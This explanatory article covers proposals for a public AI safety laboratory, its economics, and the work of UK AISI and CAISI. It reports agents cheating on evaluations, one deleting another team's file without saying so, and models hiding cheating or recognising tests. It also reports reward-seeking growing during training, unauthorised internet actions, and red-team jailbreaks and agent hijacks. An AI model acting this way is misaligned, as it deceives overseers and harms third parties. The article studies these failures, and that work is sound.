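# Proposals for a Public AI Safety Laboratory Serving Several Private Developers

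## What a shared public safety laboratory is and why it is proposed

A public AI safety laboratory is a proposed government or international institution that would work on the safety of AI systems for several competing companies at once. It would research why AI models behave as they do and how to make them safer, test the companies' models, and build tools, such as test suites and monitoring software, that any of the companies could use. Each company would still train its own models with its own staff and money, and compete with the others to sell them. The closest existing bodies are the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

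The companies are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are good. The weights make up the model, so anyone who copies them has it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do. These can differ. For example, a model may be able to write an attack on a computer network, refuse when a user asks for one, and comply when the user rewords the request.

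How much an evaluator can find out about a model depends on their access to it. With black-box access, they can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, as a customer does. With white-box access, they can also inspect or alter its weights and internal computations. If the model refuses a dangerous request, an evaluator with black-box access learns only that it refused that wording on that occasion, while one with white-box access can retrain the model slightly to check whether it had the dangerous ability all along.

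### How it differs from its neighbours

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) draws a comparison with the American National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. A public AI laboratory would do the equivalent of the crash tests. Setting standards and punishing companies that miss them is a regulator's work. A laboratory can exist without those powers, although some proposals would give it a few of them.

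A laboratory with access to several developers' models could run the same test on all of them and compare the results, which no single developer can do. A developer's own safety team works only on that company's models, and the company decides what the team may publish. However, in-house teams do much of the same research as a separate laboratory would, usually with better access than any outsider has. Chatham House, the London international-affairs institute, treats this as a serious objection to a separate laboratory, because the best safety research may happen alongside frontier development, and moving researchers out could leave them less able to watch for risks there.

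An outside auditor paid by the developer is more independent of the company, though perhaps less so than it appears, because the developer picks the auditor and can pick a different one next year. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) states that AI safety claims now rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on vendors that companies select. An auditor also works under a contract, usually on a particular product, and has little reason to spend three years on a question that no client has asked.

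A public safety laboratory is most easily confused with a government project that builds frontier models itself, because the slogan "a CERN for AI" covers both. CERN, the European physics laboratory founded in 1954, pooled money for particle accelerators that no member country could have afforded alone. Some people who use the slogan want a public institution that would build safer AI systems of its own, while others want one that would study safety and leave development to the companies. Only the second is a public laboratory in the sense defined above. Chatham House points out that a laboratory that trains no frontier models is unlikely to control the most capable systems, so it depends on developers to give it access to theirs.

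### The economic argument

Economists call a good public if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can stop others from using it. A stable climate is the standard example, and published safety knowledge also qualifies. If one developer publishes a method for detecting that a model is concealing its reasoning, every other developer can use it without taking anything away from the first, and the first cannot stop them. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues make the standard argument that markets may supply too little safety work because a company pays for its own work but cannot capture all the benefit. Each company can also hold back in the hope that another will pay.

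A little notation makes it easier to see when this happens. Suppose a piece of research costs *c*, is worth *b* to each of *n* developers, and is worth *e* to everybody outside the industry. A developer acting alone will pay for it if *b* > *c*. The work is worth doing if *nb* + *e* > *c*. Between those two conditions, when

*b* < *c* < *nb* + *e*,

the research is worth doing and no developer has a reason to do it alone. To take invented figures, let there be five developers, a cost of $10 million and a benefit to each of $4 million. The industry as a whole would gain $20 million for an outlay of $10 million, before anyone counts the public's share, and still each of the five would lose $6 million by going first.

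The developers could in principle share the cost themselves, but these rivals would have to agree on what to study, how much each pays and who may see the results. Each would also gain more if the other four funded the work without it. Paying for the work out of taxes removes that last problem, and it also involves the people counted in *e*, who would have no say in an agreement among developers.

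When a developer keeps a finding secret, the knowledge becomes what economists call a club good, which is still undiminished by use but open only to members. If the benefit rises to $12 million per developer, all five will pay for the research. If they all do it in secret, the industry will spend $50 million on what $10 million would have bought. A smaller company that cannot raise $10 million will go without the research.

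Free-riding and duplication are separate problems with competition between developers, and they require different things from a laboratory. Developers can free-ride on results that others publish, but may have to duplicate results that others keep secret. A public budget supplies the money that is missing when developers free-ride. When they duplicate work, the money is already there, so the laboratory instead needs the developers' consent to pass on their findings, or a way to produce those findings itself.

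Beyond ordinary commercial caution, that consent may be hard to get because of what Blomquist and colleagues describe as an entanglement between safety and capability. Some safety measures also make models more capable, and some need capable models to work at all. A developer that shares a technique for making its models more reliable may therefore help others build a better product as well as a safer one. Governments have a similar worry, since a shared safety advance could spread abilities with military uses.

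The last part of the argument would hold even if safety research cost nothing. A company that has trained a model wants to report that it is safe, whether or not that is true, so outsiders learn little when the company reports a pass. This hurts careful companies most, because they cannot show that their pass means more than a careless rival's. If competitors graded one another, they would be biased toward reporting failures. A tester that gains nothing from either result and gives every developer the same test would help, and this is a large part of the case for making the laboratory public. But a government can also have reasons to want a particular result, so public ownership alone does not guarantee impartial testing.

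### The reply from commercial gain

One reply to this argument is that safety helps developers sell their models. Businesses do not want to buy a model that leaks their data, deletes their files or embarrasses them in front of customers, and a developer whose model does these things will lose contracts to one whose model does not. In the notation above, *b* is often larger than *c*. The economist Mancur Olson used the term "privileged group" for a group containing members with enough resources and enough at stake to provide a public good whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to great powers, but it also fits a large company fairly well. Entanglement supports the reply too, because if the method that makes a model follow instructions faithfully also makes it useful, the developer will gladly pay for it.

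This reply seems right for much safety work, and a public laboratory that repeated such work would waste its budget. The reply is weaker where the harm falls on people who are not customers. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, the victims cannot respond by cancelling a contract, so *e* is very large while *b* may be small. (Liability and reputation narrow that gap somewhat, though a company cannot lose more than it owns.) The reply is also weaker for research whose most likely result is bad news about a product already on sale.

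Chatham House reports that supporters of a CERN-like body also expect companies to undersupply shared resources such as benchmarks of robustness, auditing tools, and datasets for measuring harmful bias. A benchmark is most valuable when everyone uses the same one, and that value goes to the people comparing models, most of whom did not pay to build it.

The public-good argument therefore supports public funding only for particular kinds of safety research. It implies that developers may under-provide this research but does not establish by how much. A reader who thinks that customers, insurers and courts already make developers pay for most of the harm they cause will see a small gap and want a small laboratory, which is consistent with the theory.

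### Pooling the safety work or merging the developers

If rivalry between developers causes these problems, a government could end it by merging their work into one project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a scenario in which the US government brings AGI development under its direct control. A merged project would avoid much of the problem described above, because it would have no domestic competitor to free-ride on or hide findings from, and it could spend on safety without losing customers to a faster rival. It might also protect its model weights better. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by RAND, the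 American research organisation, that without government help, companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing their weights.

The argument for pooling only safety work is that merging the developers entirely would also eliminate rival teams. Separate developers train on different data, use different methods and disagree about which dangers matter. When one makes a mistake, another may get a conflicting result, and it has a competitive incentive to point this out. Staff who lose an argument at one company can take it to another. In a single project, a leader's wrong assumption would affect every model, and the people best placed to object would work for that leader.

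Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to merge, but lists safeguards for a merged project. Each line of safety research would have its own team, because nobody yet knows which lines will succeed. The project would also have an internal audit group, a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks, a protected channel for dissent, and a board with legal authority to block the training of a new model. Several of these safeguards would recreate within one organisation a kind of disagreement that already exists between separate companies. They may do so more reliably, since internal teams would have full access to the project's work, whereas companies see little of their rivals' work. But a single leadership would control the teams' budgets and could merge the teams.

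It is unclear how often rival developers catch one another's errors. They usually have only black-box access to each other's models, hire from the same pool of people, and borrow each other's methods, so they may well share the mistakes that matter most. Competition also makes them hurry. A public laboratory doesn't remove that pressure, so someone who thinks haste is the main danger could reasonably prefer a merger of the developers. The laboratory can also reintroduce part of the merger's weakness if every developer relies on its tests, because a flaw in those tests would then affect every developer's safety case. People who prefer pooling safety work to a merger are betting that independent development is worth keeping and that developers can share this work through a laboratory without all coming to think alike.

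### The two existing institutes

The British government founded UK AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of its international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to signal a focus on crime and national security. The institute began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A reorganisation on 22 July 2026 moved that department's functions to other ministries and responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The institute describes its work as research and infrastructure for understanding what advanced AI can do, and developing and testing ways to reduce the risks. It also works with developers and other governments to influence how companies build AI. This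 comes close to the three functions of a public laboratory, plus an advisory role. At the end of November 2026, the institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

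CAISI has had three names in three years. The US Commerce Department created it under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. Leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the administration's testing guidelines. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The last change probably follows from an instruction reported at the end of September in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Morales, 2026).

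The centre assesses the safety of new AI models and works out how such assessments should be done. It still belongs to the Commerce Department through NIST, whose head is also the centre's acting director, but it has become less clear who is in charge. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there and answer to two presidential advisers. ABC News found that the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular systems. It also found that critics feared political influence over the centre's findings, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring it more money. The centre has continued to work on methods in public, and its draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) went out for comment on 24 November. Congress may yet write the centre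 into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House panel advanced a bill in June to do so.

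## Choosing research that a developer cannot do alone

A public laboratory will have far more possible projects than staff, so it will need a way to turn most of them down. It can decide on many of them by asking whether a single developer could do the project, whether it would, and whether anyone else would believe the result if it did.

If a developer could do a project, would do it, and would be believed, the laboratory should leave the project alone. For example, a company can check whether its own model fills in a spreadsheet correctly, it has a commercial reason to do so, and few people would doubt the result. If any of the three conditions fails, the project deserves a closer look, and what the laboratory would have to supply depends on which one fails. A developer that could not do the work lacks something it needs, such as access to a rival's unreleased model or a state secret. A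 developer that would not do the work would usually gain less from it than it costs (*b* < *c*), so public money may be enough. If outsiders would not believe the developer, the laboratory needs to be independent and to run a test that could have come out badly.

Firms such as Gray Swan and Irregular, and research organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, already test models from several developers. If they do a project well, a government doesn't have to do it, even if no developer could have done it alone. So the laboratory has to do better than the best of these organisations as well as the developers' in-house teams, which weakens the case for some of the obvious projects.

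### Comparing rival models

Any developer can run its own tests on a competitor's released model, and companies routinely publish such comparisons when they launch a product. Few people trust these comparisons, because the company chose the tests, the settings and the number of attempts, and it benefits from choices that favor its own model.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much those choices can matter. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights. DeepSeek's own figures showed it performing about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI tested it in April 2026 and found its performance closest to that of GPT-5, which was eight months old.

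CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains and fixed the list before it saw any results. It gave every model the same token budget (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and the same scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools. To make sure that it was running V4 Pro properly, it first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. It also included two tests whose questions are not public. Five of the nine results, with Opus 4.6 for comparison, were:

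| Benchmark | Questions public? | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | Yes | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Drawn from a university platform | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | No | 63% | 46% |

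CAISI combined such scores into one number using a method borrowed from school testing. The method assumes that a model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)), and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, a score 200 points higher means triple the odds of solving a given task. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800.

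The gap is much wider on the two unpublished tests than on the science questions. DeepSeek's training data may have included public test questions or similar ones, or DeepSeek may have picked benchmarks that suited its model, as any company might. CAISI's results don't show which explanation is right, and the tests also require different skills. But DeepSeek was unlikely to report either problem about itself.

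Even under identical conditions, the measured lag depends on which tasks the tester chooses. UK AISI found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models, including V4 Pro, trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The lag had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. These findings are compatible with CAISI's estimate of eight months, which averages over five domains, but anyone who quotes a lag should specify the tasks it covers.

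Test results also depend on how many tokens a model is allowed to use. UK AISI caps one suite of cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable from year to year. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with that budget, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. The institute acknowledges that results under the cap understate what models can do. To find out how dangerous a model could be, a tester should give it as many tokens as a determined attacker would. To compare two models, the tester should give both the same number, so the two purposes will often require separate sets of runs.

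A public institute that keeps testing for years has a clearer advantage in comparisons over time. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brought together two years of tests on many companies' models. In late 2023, models completed 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, and by December 2025 UK AISI put the figure at 50%. A developer's own series would cover only its own models, and the developer could end it if the results became unfavorable.

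Public ownership doesn't guarantee that others will believe the comparison. In September 2025 CAISI compared three earlier DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak (a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. Differences of that size are hard to produce just by choosing favorable tests. But the White House had ordered the evaluation as part of its plan for winning in AI, and the Commerce Secretary announced it with the words "American AI dominates", so readers in Beijing or Brussels would have good reason to examine the results closely. Fixing the list of benchmarks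 in advance and including some chosen by the other side helps make such comparisons more credible.

Private outsiders also test AI agents. In December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan ranked agents by how often they cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models on this measure, and the firm keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent told to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

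A startup thus made the comparison of rivals under identical conditions that people want from a public laboratory, and the institutes have themselves relied on that firm. In spring 2025, Gray Swan (2025) ran a month-long contest with UK AISI in which members of the public made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times. CAISI has since drawn on another Gray Swan contest, with 13 models and more than 250,000 attempts. NIST reports that at least one attack worked on every model, and that more capable models were not always harder to hijack.

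A public body might have tested the models in the December ranking before their release, and it would have had no customers among the companies it ranked. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy. A public body's most useful addition to the ranking would probably have been more scenarios.

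### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose that one model really cheats 0.8% of the time and another 4.1%. A tester wants a 5% significance level, meaning that two equally honest models would appear to differ only one time in twenty. They also want 80% power, meaning that they would detect the real difference four times in five. With *p*₁ = 0.008 and *p*₂ = 0.041, the standard approximation for the number of runs per model is

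*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The answer is about 340 runs. The number is large because both rates are low: in 100 runs the first model would cheat about once and the second about four times, and chance alone often produces a difference like that.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, as coin tosses are. Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and ran each variant five times, which makes at least 125 runs per model. Runs within a scenario are not independent, because they share the same files, instructions and tempting shortcut. If an agent deletes the other team's file on its first attempt, it will quite likely do so on the next four, so those four runs mostly measure the same weakness again.

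Statisticians adjust for this with a design effect. If each scenario has *m* runs and the correlation between runs in the same scenario is *ρ*, then the total number of runs is worth only

total runs / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Take *ρ* = 0.5 as an invented example. With five runs in each of 25 scenarios, the divisor is 3, and 125 runs are worth about 42. To reach the equivalent of 340, a tester would need 1,020 runs spread over 204 scenarios. Running the original 25 scenarios 41 times each would cost the same amount of computing and be worth only 49 independent runs. However often the tester repeats them, the total never gets past 50.

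This matters only for learning how the model behaves on tasks in general. Someone who cares only about these 25 scenarios can learn all they need by repeating them. Giving both models the same scenarios also helps a little, because an unusually tempting scenario will affect both.

Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, about the width that 140 independent runs would produce. If the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra also rests on the equivalent of about 140 independent runs, the 3.3-point gap between the two models has a margin of error of roughly 3.6 points. The data therefore don't settle which of the two cheats more. There is no reasonable doubt that Grok 4.7 cheats far more than either.

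A good scenario takes a skilled person days to write but costs very little to rerun, so the scarce resource is skilled labor, which public money can buy. That may not require a public laboratory, since a government that wanted a better ranking of cheating rates could pay Gray Swan, or someone else, to write another 180 scenarios.

### Tests that need secret knowledge

Judged by the three questions, testing models on secret subjects is the clearest case for a public laboratory. An examiner has to know the right answer to mark a model's advice on designing a weapon, and governments keep some of those answers secret. They also keep secret some of the methods that hostile states use to break into networks. A developer's staff usually cannot write such tests or see the marking scheme, and neither can a firm like Gray Swan.

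There is little published evidence that a public laboratory can do research that a developer cannot do alone, perhaps inevitably. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek used some private benchmarks that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits both institutes with national-security expertise and describes two projects under voluntary agreements, after which OpenAI changed its products.

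The first concerned ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and a computer on a person's behalf. In July 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in it. Its team initially thought that other protections would prevent attackers from using the flaws. It then combined the flaws with an agent hijack, in which an attacker gets the agent to follow the attacker's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

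The second project took longer, running from May to August 2025. UK AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the internal models that monitor for misuse. The institute looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. When it found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the system and the institute tried again.

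UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed its software, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its classifiers, the models that flag dangerous content. It also closed configuration gaps that let harmful material through without triggering moderation. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they found one.

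These are good results. OpenAI had its own testers and several outside ones, who spent more than 5,000 hours on its biological safeguards, and the institutes still found problems to fix. But the account comes from OpenAI, and it gives no success rates from before and after the changes. UK AISI's short post, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirms the access and calls the collaboration successful. Some of the failures would also have been much harder to find without privileges that no real attacker has.

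Both projects seem to have succeeded because their teams combined knowledge of security or biology with knowledge of machine learning, and had unusual access. Neither project clearly depended on a secret, and OpenAI could have hired such a team. The projects therefore show that a public institute can find what a company's own testers miss, but they are not evidence about classified tests.

A classified test also does badly on the third question. Other researchers cannot rerun it, so the public has to take the government's word for the result. The developer may not learn much more, because telling it why its model failed would reveal classified information, and without that explanation it wouldn't know what to fix. A laboratory that did this work would need a compromise, such as giving the developer a list of topics to block without explaining what makes them dangerous.

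### Checking a company's safety claims

A laboratory can replicate a company's claim by rerunning the company's test or by testing the claim in a new way. A rerun catches mistakes in how the company ran the test, and a new test can also show that the original was the wrong one to use. CAISI did both with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its rerun of GPQA-Diamond matched the company's result, and if it had stopped there, it would have given government backing to a claim that its other tests did not support. For a laboratory with limited staff, new tests are usually the better use of time.

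A new test added to what was known about the safety of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. In its safety overview, OpenAI stated that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. Later that month, UK AISI published simulations of one such violation, the supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software that the target relies on. *Updates on AISI's work* reported that, in these simulations, Astra carried out such attacks without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

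Both statements can be true, since a model can improve on average and get worse at one thing. But a bank deciding whether to let Astra work on its code would want to know what got worse. OpenAI had already added a caution on 9 September. Its revised *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests, explains that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

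That caution applies to public testers as well. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research in a simulated job as a research assistant at an AI company. It reported initial evidence against such tendencies in the unreleased Opus 4.5.

However, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 could tell the institute's sabotage tests from real use when asked to. A model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being tested. On ordinary tasks in the same test software, all the models did little better than guessing, so Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 probably recognised the sabotage tests from the scenarios themselves. The test results therefore give only limited reassurance about Opus 4.5. A developer could have produced them too, but fewer people would have believed a reassuring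 result from the company about to sell the model.

Rival developers can also check each other's models. In a 2025 pilot that no government had to arrange, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Felstead (2025) cites the pilot in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* as an example of joint testing, and argues that such work can avoid blind spots unique to one company.

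A public body could have improved the design by giving both companies a common set of tests. Each company brought its own, so a difference between the two sets of results could come from the models or from the tests, and a common set would have removed that doubt. A public body could also have brought in Google DeepMind and the other developers, and repeated the exercise for each new model. Felstead adds that fear of antitrust law may deter companies from working together directly, and a go-between would lessen that fear. Rivals' bias toward reporting each other's failures may be weaker in an exchange like this one, because each company knows that the other is about to publish results on its models.

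The institutes add much less when they confirm bad news that the developer has already announced. On 1 December 2026 UK AISI reported on Zero Energy, a new cyber range (a simulated company network for practising attacks). Designers plant a weakness in most such ranges, but UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had none planted. The models had to find their own way into a network that had been through a security review, and the institute switched off their cyber safeguards for the test. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the last one, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

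Zero Energy is an impressively designed test with a striking result. But OpenAI had already concluded that Astra met its "critical" threshold for cyber risk, after the model broke out of a browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing firm Irregular, had also found that offensive use of the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems. Irregular had seen no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, so Zero Energy extended the public record, but it's harder to see what OpenAI would do differently because of it.

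The third question explains why. Outsiders have little reason to doubt a company that calls its own product dangerous, although calling a model "too powerful to release" also advertises it. The British government may have wanted the result for its own defences, which is a fair use of a national institute. A laboratory meant to give developers what they can't get alone should put most of its checking into claims that a model is safe.

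### Failures across several companies' training runs

The hardest of the three questions for a developer is whether a fault in its model comes from its own choices or from practices that all developers share. A developer can't answer this by studying only its own models. Suppose a company's agents start to cheat on tests after a change in training. If agents at four other companies started cheating at the same stage, the cause is probably in the shared method. Otherwise, the company should look at its own data.

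UK AISI has half of what such a study needs. In July 2026, its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined models from several developers on the same kind of cyber task. Each model had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, and the rules limited which systems it could attack. The institute counted a model as cheating when it went outside those limits, for example by searching the internet for the answer or attacking the software that ran the test.

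Every model tried to cheat some of the time. In one test that the institute had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own systems. Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable way to detect cheating, because they didn't consistently admit what they had done. They described it as wrong less than half the time.

Another AI model counted the cases by reading a record of everything each model had done. It may have missed some, so UK AISI presents the rates as lower bounds. CAISI had the same problem when it searched old test records for cheating. People checked every case that its tool flagged, but NIST warns that the tool may have overlooked others and that its figures are not absolute claims about any model.

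More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones. UK AISI takes this to mean that the details of each company's training shape the behaviour. That is a reasonable guess, and the obvious next step would be to examine the training, but the institute saw only the finished models. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, it also lacked full access to the written reasoning.

The other half of the study has already been done for one company. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, with no public body involved. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and an automated grader scores it. The researchers wanted to know whether the model learns to do what its developers intend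 or whatever it believes the grader rewards. Normally nobody can tell, because both lead to the same behaviour.

To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of the model from the same stage on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then received a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. A model that ignored the grader would not break more promises just because it believed the grader rewarded doing so.

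An early stage of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. At a later stage the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Each figure comes from about 300 trials, which gives a sampling error of roughly 7 points on the first gap and 5 on the second, so chance does not explain the growth. Across 14 coding tests, where the conflict was over harmless style choices, the preference for the grader also tended to rise during training.

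In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues applied the same measurement to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and to a version of it that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 points in the original and 86 in the version trained to cheat. This suggests that a company that accidentally rewards cheating may get a model that follows its grader's preferences more in general.

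On the first two questions, a developer could do this work, and one did. The result is also believable, since OpenAI put its name to unflattering findings about its own model. But the work doesn't include other companies. Its three hundred trials provide a lot of evidence about one training run and almost none about whether the next will go the same way, just as repeating a scenario doesn't replace writing a new one.

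A public laboratory could repeat the measurement on saved stages from, say, four developers, and record how each had built its graders. If the gap grew in all four, every developer would have reason to suspect reinforcement learning itself. If it grew in two, the laboratory could look for what those two had in common, though with only four runs it would also find many coincidences. Companies would have to let an outsider retrain copies of unfinished models, which is a lot to ask. But this study seems to offer the most of any work in this section, and no developer can do it alone. Private evaluators seldom get such access from several rivals at once.

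Less ambitious studies can start from finished models and accidents. During a UK AISI cyber test from 25 to 28 July 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute's paper, which Willison quotes, reports 19 such cases in 122 attempts. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to win over the maintainer of a real software project as part of a supply-chain attack. According to OpenAI, two of the 19 cases involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the others involved another company's models. That split does not show whose models behave worse without the number of attempts each made. Two months later, the institute published simulations of GPT-6 Astra attempting the same kind of attack, so it was soon testing one company's model for a failure seen in another's.

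Private evaluators also do some of this research. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by one such evaluator, includes 18 incidents from tests on models that companies had shared with it. The collection reports no incidents in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs.

### Common testing software and joint tests

UK AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, in April 2024, and anyone can use it for free. It handles the routine work of putting questions to a model, letting the model use tools, and having another model grade the answers. The institute has since added a library of ready-made evaluations, a toolkit for running agents in isolated environments, and Inspect Scout, a tool for searching the long records that agents produce. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it used Inspect's standard agent for the tasks that needed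 one.

Any developer could write such software, and they all have their own. Some also give tools away. Anthropic released an auditing tool, Petri, in October 2025, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) cites it. But a test suite needs somebody to fix bugs, support each new model and answer questions from strangers for years, and a company has little reason to do that for its competitors. The competitors would also be uneasy about relying on a rival's software to produce their safety results.

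This work is inexpensive and unglamorous, and it makes the comparisons earlier in this section easier to believe. If two institutes test a model with the same software and disagree, they can rule out many explanations based on software differences. The public institutes have also worked on the statistics of repeated runs. UK AISI's HiBayES is a statistical method for results that fall into groups, such as runs within scenarios. UK AISI's optstop tool keeps testing where the answer is still uncertain and stops where it is precise enough. NIST's AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their results.

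The institutes have tested models together using common methods. UK AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 that December, both before release. In July 2026 they jointly found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

A wider group, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In July 2025 it reported on a joint test of agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. One such test gave two agents tasks covering two risks in eight languages and graded everything each agent did, including its reasoning before each tool use. An agent could fail a malicious task by carrying out all or part of it. In early 2026 the network published a list of agreed practices and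 open questions, and that July it met in Seoul to continue the work.

So far the network's joint tests have been more useful for working out how to test than for finding faults in particular models. A developer could translate its tests into eight languages, but it would struggle to find people in each country who know what a convincing local fraud looks like. A national institute can find them more easily. The testers also examined how well AI models judge agents' behaviour in different languages. If an agent seems to behave worse in Korean than in English, it may be less safe in Korean, or the model that graded it may be less accurate in Korean.

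## Choosing who runs the laboratory

A study of several companies' unfinished models needs an operator that competing developers will let in and outsiders will believe. Developers would most readily open their training runs to a body they controlled, but outsiders would give little weight to a reassuring result from it. A government is easier to believe, at least when it gains nothing from the result, but companies have more reason to keep it out. The published proposals would put the laboratory under a government institute, a government contractor, a group of countries, or the companies themselves.

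### Enlarging a government institute

Enlarging an existing institute is probably the quickest way to found a public laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes turning CAISI into a larger body called CAISI+. CAISI already has agreements with developers and has found flaws that a company's own testers missed. In the Federation's view, it lacks the money, secure computers and authority to deal with the most dangerous models.

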